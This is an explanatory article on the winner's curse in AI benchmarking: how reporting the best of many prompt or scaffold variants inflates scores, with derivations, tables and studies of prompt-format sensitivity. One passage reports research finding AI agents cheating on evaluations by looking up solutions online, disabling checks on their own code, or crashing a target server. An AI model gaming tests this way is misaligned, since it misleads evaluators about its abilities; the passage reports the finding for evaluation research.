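# Winner's curse from reporting the best of many prompt and scaffold variants

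## What a best-of-many score claims to measure

When an evaluator tries many ways of prompting one AI model and reports the best result, the reported score tends to be too high. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 prompts on the same 100 test questions, and the model would answer 60% of all such questions correctly with any of the prompts. The 20 scores will still differ, because 100 questions is a small sample and luck affects each score. If that luck is independent from prompt to prompt, the best of the 20 scores will be about 69% on average. Reporting that score would overstate the model's accuracy by about nine points, even if every answer were graded correctly. Economists and statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse.

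### Benchmarks, prompts and scaffolds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, such as multiple-choice questions with an answer key or programming problems with tests that the code must pass. The score is usually the share of tasks that the model gets right. People use the score mainly to predict how the model will do on similar tasks, of which the benchmark is a sample.

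*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, gives the two readings separate names. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the questions in the set, and *generalized accuracy* is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because an estimate of generalized accuracy has to account for chance in which questions were included.

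The winner's curse depends on the difference between a prompt's observed score and its true score. The *observed score* is the prompt's average on the tasks that the evaluator ran. The *true score* is the average it would get over the whole population of tasks from which the test came, which nobody can measure directly. If a reader cared only about the 100 questions in the test, the draw of questions would no longer matter, and only run-to-run randomness in the model's answers could inflate a prompt's score.

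A *prompt* is the text that the evaluator wraps around each task. It contains the instructions, the required answer format and sometimes a few worked examples. Longer tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large program, also need a *scaffold* (sometimes called a harness), the software that gives the model tools, memory and a control loop. The loop passes the result of each action back to the model, which then produces the next action. The evaluator also picks settings, such as how long the model may reason before it answers. A *variant* is one complete combination of prompt, settings and scaffold used to run a fixed model on a task. Changing any part of the combination, including the answer format or the worked examples, makes a new variant.

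Evaluators have a good reason to try more than one prompt. A model that can answer a question may still lose the mark because it misreads the instructions or formats its reply in a way the marking program cannot parse. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that a poor result with one prompt reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one. Its guidance treats the search for suitable prompts and settings, which evaluators call *capability elicitation*, as a normal part of testing.

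The search matters even more in tests of dangerous abilities, since a malicious user will not stop at the first prompt. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several techniques beyond rewording the prompt. An evaluator can give the model a command line or internet access, have it generate several answers and keep the best, or have several copies criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training computation would have.

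Changing only the scaffold can change how models rank. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared scaffolds on part of *τ*-bench, a benchmark in which models handle customer-service requests with software tools. Switching scaffolds moved one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet under one scaffold and came last of three models under another. But each pairing of model and scaffold had only 15 tasks, with one attempt at each, so a difference of 0.267 is four tasks, and some of it may be luck.

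### Four quantities behind one number

Suppose an evaluator tries five variants of a model on 100 questions and publishes the top score, 71%. The numbers below are invented, and no real evaluator could fill in the right-hand column.

| Variant | Observed score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 61% |
| B | 66% | 62% |
| C (the winner) | 71% | 64% |
| D | 63% | 66% |
| E | 57% | 57% |
| F (never tried) | none | 72% |

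The 71% is the *winner's observed score*, an accurate record of what happened on those 100 questions. Someone who uses variant C on new questions should expect 64%, the *winner's true score*. Someone who writes a sensible prompt without searching will score more like the *typical variant*, whose true score is 62% if "typical" means the average of the five. The *ceiling*, the highest true score that any variant of the model could reach, is 72%, and it belongs to a variant the evaluator never thought of.

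A reader could reasonably take the published number for any of the four, and there is no settled convention for which one it represents. When NIST asked for comments on a draft guide in early 2026, it wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and transparent evaluations were only beginning to emerge.

The winning variant, C, has an observed score nine points above the typical variant's. Seven of those points are luck, the gap between C's observed and true scores. The other two are real, because C is a somewhat better way of running the model than the average of the five variants. In the opening example, all nine points were luck. In another evaluation, where one prompt fixed a formatting error that had ruined half the answers, nearly the whole gap might be real. A reader who sees only the top score cannot tell how much of the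 gap is luck.

The evaluator also picked C over D because of luck. D has the highest true score of the five variants, but C scored higher in this evaluation.

*Selection inflation* is the name for the luck, taken as an average:

selection inflation = E[winner's observed score − winner's true score]

Here E stands for the average over many repetitions of the whole exercise, each with a new draw of tasks and possibly a new winner. In any one repetition, the winner can score below its true level. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) defines the winner's curse on public leaderboards by the same formula, with competing models in place of variants. In that analysis, each score is an unbiased estimate on its own, and picking the highest one introduces the bias. The same bias would arise if a developer entered several private versions of a model on a leaderboard and published only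 the best.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions. The retrospective question is which candidate happened to score highest on the tasks used in the search. The operational question is, if someone reran the same search with the same budget, how well the variant it returned would do on fresh tasks, on average. With a different 100 questions, the search in the table might have returned D, whose true score is 66%, or B, whose true score is 62%. The average of such true scores over reruns answers the operational question, and it measures the search rather than the winning variant. A company that plans to tune prompts for many products needs that average more than it needs the true score of one prompt.

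Safety evaluators usually want to know the ceiling. Luck inflates a score by an amount unrelated to how much ability remains untapped, though some evaluators may welcome the inflation as an error on the safe side. Running more questions reduces this inflation but doesn't change the ceiling. The 71% in the table is close to the ceiling by accident. In the opening example, if no prompt could take the model past 60%, the reported 69% would describe an ability the model doesn't have under any prompt.

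### Selection set and held-out set

Nobody can observe a true score, so evaluators estimate it by keeping some tasks out of the search. The *selection set* (often called the "development set") contains the tasks whose scores the evaluator uses to choose a variant. The *held-out set* contains tasks not used to write or choose any variant. The chosen variant's score on the held-out set can still be off by chance, but it is as likely to be too low as too high, because the variant wasn't chosen for doing well on those tasks.

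That definition includes "writing" as well as "choosing" because an evaluator who reads a wrong answer and rewords the prompt to prevent it has used that question, even without comparing two scores on it. For this reason, the International Network recommends three separate groups of tasks: perhaps two to five for getting to know the model's behaviour, a larger group for tuning, and a final group that evaluators do not look at until tuning is over. Only the final group counts as held-out. The network calls tuning on the tasks that supply the published result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

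*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures selection inflation in experiments where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model receives the current instruction, a description of the task and four failures, then writes four new versions. The experimenters calculate inflation by subtracting accuracy on held-out tasks from the loop's own score on a selection set.

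### Where the term comes from

The term "winner's curse" comes from the oil industry. In the early 1960s the Atlantic Refining Company won almost everything it bid for at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico, then found that it had overbid. Management asked the company's researchers for a better method. Ed Capen, who worked in the research department, later told the story to AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine. He, Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell published their method in a 1971 article on competitive bidding, where the magazine says the term first appeared.

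Nobody knows before drilling how much oil lies under a tract, so every company bids on an estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, some are too high, and "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize". *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 paper, quotes this passage from the three engineers and supports their hypothesis with a mathematical model. The engineers' remedy was to bid only around 30% of one's own estimate. Thaler (1988) describes a classroom version in which a teacher auctions a jar of coins to the students. The average bid will very probably fall short of the jar's value, and the winning bid will exceed it.

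Kagel and Levin point out in their encyclopedia entry *Winner's Curse* that the oil in the ground in these auctions is worth essentially the same to every bidder, so the companies are all estimating one number. The opening example's 20 prompts, each with a true score of 60%, also give 20 estimates of one number. Unlike an oil company, which loses its own money when it overbids, an evaluator who reports the top prompt's score leaves the consequences of the error to whoever relies on that score.

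Real variants usually differ in quality, which makes their case closer to the general decision problem described in *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). An analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, because the selection favours options whose estimates erred upward. In the paper's simplest illustration, quoted on the EA Forum, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

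In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the analyst is still right to choose the option that looks best given the available estimates, and that only the forecast of its value is too high. Similarly, an evaluator with no other information about the prompts should use variant C but should not promise that it will score 71%.

Gelman regards the two curses as mathematically similar, and recent papers often use the older name for both. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) extends the term to choices based on a fitted statistical model's predictions. In its constructed example, the model is accurate overall but wrong where data are sparse, and the optimizer picks a treatment from that region. None of the predicted benefit is real, and splitting the data does not reveal this. A held-out benchmark score is safer in this respect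 because the evaluator runs the chosen variant and marks its answers instead of predicting them.

### Leaked questions and cheating

Two other faults can raise benchmark scores even when the evaluator has run only one variant. *Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or their answers, so the model can score higher than it would on unseen material. Keeping the questions private reduces that risk but does not reduce selection inflation, which, as Xu and colleagues note, comes from sampling noise and so persists on private benchmarks.

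The other fault is cheating on the task. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define it as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how its designers implemented it. They searched the records of past evaluations at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where they work, for examples. On two public benchmarks of hacking and programming skill, they found models that looked up solutions online and models that disabled the checks on their own code. Each kind of cheating produced successes in 0.1% to 0.3% of the records. On an internal benchmark of software vulnerabilities, models succeeded in 4.8% of the records by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. All these rates are lower bounds. Hamin and Edelman classify the online lookups as "solution contamination", although the model finds the answer during the test and not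 in its training data.

A held-out set exposes selection inflation but may miss leaked questions and loopholes in the marking program. If the held-out questions leaked too, the score stays high on them, and a loophole works just as well on new tasks. Searching over variants can even make cheating more likely to reach the published result. Suppose one scaffold out of ten allows internet access, and the model uses it to find published solutions. That scaffold may well win, and its score will hold up on every held-out task whose solution is also online.

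## How taking the maximum inflates a score

The selection inflation, nine points in the opening example, is the product of two numbers. The first is how far luck typically moves a single prompt's score. The second is how far above its true score the luckiest of 20 prompts tends to land, in multiples of that typical error.

### The error in a single score

Suppose a variant has true score *p* and the evaluator runs it on *m* randomly drawn tasks. The number of tasks it passes will vary from draw to draw, like the number of heads in *m* tosses of a biased coin. The usual measure of the resulting variation in the score is the *standard error*:

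e = √(p(1 − p) / m)

With a true score of p = 0.6 and m = 100, the standard error e is 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. About two thirds of measured scores fall within one standard error of the true score, here between 55% and 65%, and about 95% fall within two.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends printing the standard error in parentheses with every benchmark score. The method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. The derivation below uses the same approximation.

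*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In the opening example, using an exact count of right answers instead changes the inflation by only about a tenth of a point. The approximation is less accurate near the ends of the scale. A variant with a true score of 95% on 20 tasks also has a standard error of 4.9 points. The best of 20 such scores would almost always be 100%, an inflation of five points, but the normal approximation would put it at 104%.

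### The best of several equal variants

The bias already appears with two variants. Suppose they have the same true score, and call their errors on one test *a* and *b*. The larger error equals the midpoint of the two plus half the distance between them:

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

If two variants have the same true score, and their measured scores have independent normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation e, the midpoint of the measured scores equals the true score on average. The higher score is the midpoint plus half the distance between the two scores. That distance is never negative and averages 1.13e, so the higher score overstates the true score by an average of 0.56e.

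The best observed score is, on average, at least as high as the best true score, whatever the shape of the error distribution. The shape affects only the size of the bias. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) derive the direction of the bias from Jensen's inequality in *Valuing Winners*, a study of how to choose the best treatment from a randomised experiment. The maximum is a convex function, and the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the averages.

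For N equal variants with independent errors, the size is

selection inflation ≈ e × k(N)

where k(N) is the average value of the largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation one):

k(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. A particular draw is the largest, with value x, if it lands at x and the other N − 1 all fall below x, which gives the product φ(x)Φ(x)^(N−1). The factor N appears because any of the N draws could be the largest, and the integral averages x over all its possible values.

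This integral has no convenient closed form for more than a few draws. The second column below comes from a table of numerical values for N from 2 to 200 in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The last column applies those values to variants whose true score is 60%, each tested on 100 questions.

| Variants tried (N) | k(N) | √(2 ln N) | Inflation in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 2.8 |
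| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 11.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 12.3 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 3.26 | 13.5 |

A separate calculation agrees with these values. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives 3.078 as the average distance between the highest and lowest of ten draws. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) notes that this distance is twice the expected maximum because the bell curve is symmetric, so the expected maximum is 1.54.

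The third column, √(2 ln N), is a common shortcut. It is an upper bound on k(N) and gets close only when N is very large. For 20 variants it is 31% too high and would predict an inflation of 12 points in the opening example. For two variants it is more than double the right value. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the largest and smallest values in normal samples, gives a much better approximation, (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴, which is 1.87 for N = 20.

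In the opening example, the average inflation is 4.9 × 1.87 = 9.1 points, so a true accuracy of 60% gives an average best score of about 69%. This assumes independent errors, as when each prompt has its own 100 questions. If the prompts share questions, their errors are partly correlated, which usually makes the inflation smaller. With independent errors, the best score falls below 60% less than once in a million tests, because all 20 scores would have to fall below 60%.

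### When the variants really differ

Real prompts and scaffolds are seldom equally good. Suppose the true scores of the variants themselves follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, so that s measures the spread. Each observed score then differs from the average variant's true score for two independent reasons, real quality and luck. Variances of independent quantities add, so the observed scores have standard deviation √(s² + e²). The winner's expected lead over the average variant is

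k(N) × √(s² + e²)

Part of this lead is real. Among variants with a given observed lead, the average share due to quality is s²/(s² + e²), because quality contributes that share of the variance. The rest is luck:

real part = k(N) × s² / √(s² + e²)

luck = k(N) × e² / √(s² + e²)

The luck term is the selection inflation, and it reduces to e × k(N) when s is zero, as before. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* derives the same split and identifies it with the breeder's equation from genetics. In that equation, when a farmer breeds from the largest animals, the offspring keep only the heritable share of their parents' size advantage.

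With s = 3 points, e = 4.9 points and N = 20, the observed scores have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and the winner leads the average variant by 10.7 points. Real differences between variants account for 9/33, or 27%, of the variance in observed scores, so 2.9 points of the lead are real and the other 7.8 are luck.

The chosen variant is also, on average, worse than the best one available. The best true score among the 20 variants averages 5.6 points above the mean (3 × 1.87), but the chosen variant's true score averages only 2.9 points above it. Decision theorists call this 2.7-point difference *regret*. Berman and colleagues show that the winner's overstatement of its own true score always equals its overstatement of the best true score plus the regret. Here, 7.8 = 5.1 + 2.7. The same identity holds in the earlier table of five variants: variant C's 71% was seven points above its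 own true score and five above variant D's, and the regret from choosing C instead of D was two points.

### Why more spread means less luck

The next table keeps 20 variants and a standard error of 4.9 points, and changes only the spread.

| Spread of true scores (s) | Winner's lead over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 | 0 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 10.7 | 2.9 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
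| 10 | 20.8 | 16.8 | 4.0 |

A larger spread in the variants' true scores widens the gap between the winner and a typical variant but shrinks the gap between the winner's observed and true scores. If all the variants are equally good, only luck separates their scores, but when they are very unequal, a good one can win without being lucky. Readers often miss that a 20-point change in a model's score from the choice of prompt therefore doesn't imply that the top score contains a great deal of luck.

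Smith and Winkler, who named the optimizer's curse, simulated a choice among three options. A programming error made their original paper understate the excess that remains when the options differ in quality, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give the right figures. The average excess is 0.85 standard errors when the options are equally good, as mentioned earlier. It falls to 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard error apart (the original paper had 0.22). When they are three standard errors apart, it is 0.07, and the evaluator picks the truly best option 98% of the time.

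Public leaderboards show a similar pattern among competing models. Xu and colleagues estimated the inflation in the top score on 14 benchmarks. On the 318 pooled tasks of LiveBench, a general benchmark, one of 81 models scored clearly above the rest, and the estimated inflation was 0.12 points. SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real programming problems, has more tasks (500), but its top score was inflated by an estimated 0.90 points. Thirteen of its 173 entries scored too close together at the top for the benchmark to separate them.

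Experimenters tested the formula on self-improvement loops, in which a model rewrites its own instructions. They divided 600 held-out tasks into a mock selection set and a remainder. In each round, they picked the rewrite that scored best on the mock set, then checked how much of its lead over the other rewrites survived on the remainder. With 16 tasks in the mock set, between 1% and 51% of the lead survived, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings and mock sets of 8 to 256 tasks, the formula's prediction of the surviving share was off by 0.064 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

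Much of that error came from assuming a bell-shaped spread. A few very bad rewrites increased the measured spread without widening the gaps among the good ones. When the experimenters used the actual distribution of quality instead of a bell curve, the average error fell to 0.034.

The same problem arises when some prompts break the answer format. Suppose ten of 20 prompts ruin most of the answers and the other ten are equally good, with a true score of 60%. The 20 true scores vary widely, but the winner is still the luckiest of ten equal prompts, so its score on 100 questions is inflated by 7.5 points on average. Putting the standard deviation of all 20 true scores into the formula would make the winner's score look far more trustworthy than it is, because the inflation depends on how far apart the best variants are.

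### More tasks, more variants

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so when all variants have the same true score, an evaluator must run four times as many tasks to halve the inflation. Xu and colleagues give the same rule for leaderboards whose top models are effectively tied. If the variants' true scores differ, extra tasks reduce the inflation faster. Once the standard error is well below the spread, the luck term is close to k(N) × e²/s, and quadrupling the tasks cuts it to about a quarter. The table shows both cases for 20 variants whose average true score is 60%.

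| Tasks per variant | Standard error | Inflation if all variants are equal | Inflation if s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.8 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 9.1 | 7.8 |
| 400 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| 1,600 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 |

Inflation grows slowly with the number of variants, because k(N) does. Going from 20 variants to 200 raises the inflation by 47%. Cutting the number of tasks by a little more than half has the same effect if the variants are equal. Most of the inflation comes early. The second variant adds 0.56 standard errors, more than twice the 0.24 added by the entire second hundred.

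An evaluator limited to 2,000 answers could therefore do better by running five variants on 400 questions each than by running 20 variants on 100 each. With s = 3, the winner of the smaller search is truly 2.7 points above the average variant, compared with 2.9 for the larger search, but luck adds only 1.8 points to its score instead of 7.8. This comparison assumes that the five variants are a random sample of the 20. The smaller search would look worse if one prompt were far better than all the others, since the evaluator might never try it.

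Measured inflation falls as the test gets larger. In the self-improvement experiments, the final instruction's score on the selection set exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when that set had 16 tasks, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Under the square-root rule, 16 times as many tasks should produce a quarter of the inflation, or about 3 to 5 points. The results match this only roughly, partly because the loops reused the same tasks in every round, while the formula covers a single selection. On the leaderboards that Xu and colleagues examined, the largest estimated inflation was 3.86 points, on a benchmark with 50 tasks, and the smallest was 0.09 points, on one with 988.

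### Why the ordinary confidence interval fails

Ordinary error bars do not account for choosing the highest score. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For one variant chosen in advance, such intervals contain the true score in about 95% of tests. In the opening example, the winner's score of 69% has an interval from 60% to 78%, and in an average case the lower end only just reaches the true score.

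The winner's 95% interval misses its true score whenever the highest of the 20 scores is more than 1.96 standard errors too high. Each score has a 97.5% chance of staying below that threshold, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%. The interval therefore contains the winner's true score only about 60% of the time. With 50 equally good variants the figure is 28%, and with 100 it is 8%.

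If the variants are equally good, adding questions to the test doesn't improve the interval's coverage. The inflation and the interval's width shrink in the same proportion, so coverage stays at 60% whether the test has 100 questions or 10,000. The interval is centred on an inflated score, and that score's standard error doesn't account for how many other scores the evaluator discarded.

With only two variants, the problem is easy to overlook. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2021) found in *Inference on Winners* that the ordinary 95% interval has reasonable coverage for the better of two options, but that coverage can fall substantially with 10 or 50. For two variants with the same true score, coverage is exactly 95%, but nearly all the misses are intervals that lie entirely above the true score. For a variant fixed in advance, half the misses would lie below it.

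An ordinary interval around the best score contains the true value much more often when one candidate is clearly better than the rest. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated 100 candidates and put an ordinary 90% interval around the best. When all the candidates were equal, the interval contained the winner's true value in 0.85% of 2,000 simulated datasets. When one candidate was truly 3.5 standard errors better than the others, coverage rose to 77.9%, and at seven standard errors it reached 88.8%. In the opening example, seven standard errors would be a lead of 34 points, which is more than most prompt searches are likely to produce.

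A confidence interval can have acceptable coverage on average and still fail whenever the wrong candidate wins. In another of their simulations, one candidate was four standard errors better than the rest, and the ordinary 90% interval covered the winner's true value 85.2% of the time. Coverage was 93.6% when the truly best candidate won and zero when any other candidate won. An evaluator who picks the wrong variant in such a case also reports an interval that excludes that variant's true score, and can't tell from the winning score that this has happened.

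### A best-of-20 score against a single score

Selection distorts a comparison most when only one side searched. Suppose one developer tries 20 prompts on its model and publishes the best score, while a rival chooses one prompt in advance and publishes its score. Both models have a true score of 60% with every prompt. The rival's score is a 21st draw from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, it is the highest of the 21 with probability 1/21, so the developer who searched appears to have the better model about 95% of the time.

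The rival can lose even if its model is better. If its model's true score is 65%, the weaker model's best of 20 scores still beats it in about 78% of tests with 100 questions each. The rival's model would have to be about nine points better to have an even chance of winning.

If both developers report the best of 20 variants on equally large tests, and their variants are similarly spread, the inflation roughly cancels when their scores are compared. It doesn't if one developer tries more variants than the other. With equally accurate variants and 100 questions, the best of 20 scores about 3.5 points higher than the best of five.

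The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.90 points of inflation that Xu and colleagues estimate for the current leaders. Their estimate covers only the selection among published entries. If a team also submitted the best of several private attempts on the same tasks, its score contains further inflation that readers cannot detect from the public results.

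The same unfairness can arise within one model, when an evaluator compares a tuned prompt with the default. The tuned prompt was chosen for having the best score of many, so its score is more likely to be inflated by luck than the default's, which had only one chance. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and found that reporting the winner's score from the search could change whether tuning appeared to beat the default.

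## How far prompt wording and format move scores

How much of a winner's lead is real depends on *s*, the spread of the variants' true scores. The examples so far used invented values of *s*. Published measurements range from half a point to tens of points, and researchers disagree about how much of the larger figures comes from the models rather than from the programs that grade their answers.

### FormatSpread

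Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the format of the prompt and kept the content of the instructions and worked examples the same. Their grammar describes a prompt as a series of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same labels in the same structure, even if they differ in capitalization, separators, spacing or the numbering of the answer options.

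In one classification task, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" from the prompt raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

Running 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 answers per task, so the researchers built FormatSpread, a search that needs fewer answers. It uses a method called Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over each format's accuracy. In every round, the program draws one random value from each distribution, runs the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's distribution. Promising formats therefore get most of the questions. The program uses half of its answers to find the best format and half to find the worst. In a trial with 320 formats and 51,200 answers, the search came within one point of the true gap between best and worst, while dividing the same number of answers evenly among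 the formats came within four.

The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst of 320 formats over 53 tasks with one worked example in the prompt.

| | LLaMA-2-70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median task | 17.1 | 6.4 |
| Mean | 22.1 | 11.0 |
| A quarter of tasks reached at least | 29.2 | 14.8 |
| Largest | 87.6 | 56.2 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. For LLaMA-2-70B, the researchers checked which valid answer the model assigned the highest probability. They could not get those probabilities from GPT-3.5, so they checked whether its reply began with the expected answer.

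Scores still varied widely between formats with larger models, more worked examples or instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions). A format that worked well for one model also did not reliably suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, switching to a different format put the other ahead by at least two points 14% of the time. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks in 2024 and found that paraphrasing the instructions also changed both the scores and the order of the models.

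Sclar and colleagues use "spread" to mean the highest format's score minus the lowest, which is a different quantity from *s*. Chance widens this gap by raising the highest score and lowering the lowest. If 320 formats all had a true score of 60% and their errors were independent, a test of 1,000 questions would still show a gap of about nine points. The formats were tested on the same questions, so chance alone would produce a smaller gap than that. Even so, GPT-3.5's median gap of six points may reflect little real difference between formats, though chance cannot explain gaps of 50 points or more.

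### Wrong answers and unread answers

A prompt's format can change a model's score even when the model chooses the same answer, because the marking program has to find the answer in the reply before checking it. Suppose the right option is C and the program reads only the first character. If the prompt asks for the letter alone, the model replies "C" and is marked right. If the prompt asks for reasoning first, the model begins "Looking at the options" and ends by choosing C, but the program reads the "L" and marks the reply wrong.

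In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) measured this failure on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions. Five small open models averaged 79.6% over four ordinary prompts. With a prompt that asked for reasoning, a first-character grader gave them 14.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers re-read the same replies, looking for phrases such as "Final answer", the average rose to 75.5%. When they instead added "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and had the model supply one letter, the average was 80.8%, so nearly all of the 65-point drop came from the grader.

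In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature comes from how answers are scored. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that GPT-4o had paraphrased from the originals. Four were open models with seven to nine billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Where they could, the researchers scored the models in two ways. The conventional method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, or extracts the answer from the reply with fixed rules. In the alternative, a second language model receives the question, the correct answer and the reply, and judges whether the reply matches the correct answer.

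On ARC-Challenge, the conventional scores of one open model, Gemma-2, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the AI judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also reports a range of 0.17 under the judge, but twelve scores with such a small standard deviation cannot span 17 points, so the correct figure is probably 0.017.) The four open models were also ranked more consistently under the judge, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that two templates rank the models in the same order.

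On MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional grader uses fixed rules to test whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent, and its scores were about as stable as the judge's.

A prompt search that selects a format the grader can parse has found a real advantage, which will hold on fresh tasks. But the advantage comes from how the grader reads answers, and repairing the grader would give every variant the same gain.

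Grading methods do not explain all of the differences in scores. Hua and colleagues did not test the LLaMA-2 models behind the largest FormatSpread results, although those results came from comparing answer probabilities, one of the methods they criticise. Karmakar and Chatterjee found wide gaps even without the prompt that asked for reasoning. When models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the best and worst of the other four prompts differed by 50 points for Mistral-7B and 8 for Phi-4-mini. Some of that difference may also come from misread answers.

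In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 53.9% on a set of contract clauses from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, when given the benchmark's standard prompt with worked examples. It answered "yes" to 98.7% of the cases, although "yes" was right for only about half. With a simpler prompt, it answered "yes" to 45.5% and its accuracy recovered. Because the answers themselves changed, regrading the original replies could not have produced this improvement.

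### Stronger models

Apart from such cases, recent models' scores usually move much less. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models questions from the American law school admission test under three very different prompts: the bare question, a description of an expert tutor and a method to follow, and a demand for a single letter. Over 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Scores so close to 100% have little room to vary, but the score of a small model that got 57% right also moved by just 1.3 points.

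Ku compared three prompts on a test of 77 questions and a larger one of 1,037. On the smaller test, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% under the three prompts, a statistically significant difference. On the larger test, it scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%. An evaluator who tried all three prompts on the smaller test and published the best score would have reported 70% for a prompt that scored 63% on the larger one.

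In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found larger effects. They altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. When they paraphrased the questions, the score gap between the best and worst versions averaged 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning. With typing and spacing errors, the gaps were 6.5 and 9.3 points. A single kind of alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

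These gaps are almost entirely losses relative to the original wording. Subtracting the reported drop from the reported gap gives the largest gain from any alteration. For paraphrases, that gain is less than 0.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and zero for GPT-5. The largest gain for either model was 1.5 points, from adding characters such as spaces and quotation marks around the prompt. Some of that gain is probably luck, because it is the best of several attempts. A careless prompt can therefore lower these models' scores by several points, but searching through rewordings of this kind gains little when the original prompt is clean.

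### The same average with different answers

Rewording questions can change many individual grades while barely changing the average score. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased the questions of four benchmarks and ran 13 models with the randomness in their output switched off. For each question, they compared the grade under the original wording with the most common grade across all wordings. Average accuracy usually moved by less than five points. One small model, Qwen 3 1.7B, scored 16.9% both ways on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but its grade changed on 23% of the questions. (The grades were correct, incorrect and not attempted, so some changes were between incorrect and not attempted.) GPT-4.1 also kept its average on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while 14% of its grades changed. On school mathematics problems,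 only 3% did.

Hua and colleagues' own data show the same pattern. To check the AI judge, human annotators graded replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the model was right under every template or wrong under every one. The researchers present this as evidence of stability, which it is for the average score. But whether the model was right depended on the template for about a quarter of all the questions, and for nearly half of the GPQA Diamond questions, which cover graduate-level science.

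Some answers change between prompts only because of run-to-run randomness, which repeated sampling can separate from the prompt's effect. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) describes a test in which the model answered each question 100 times. Polite and commanding wordings gave different results on individual questions, but the differences disappeared in the average over all questions.

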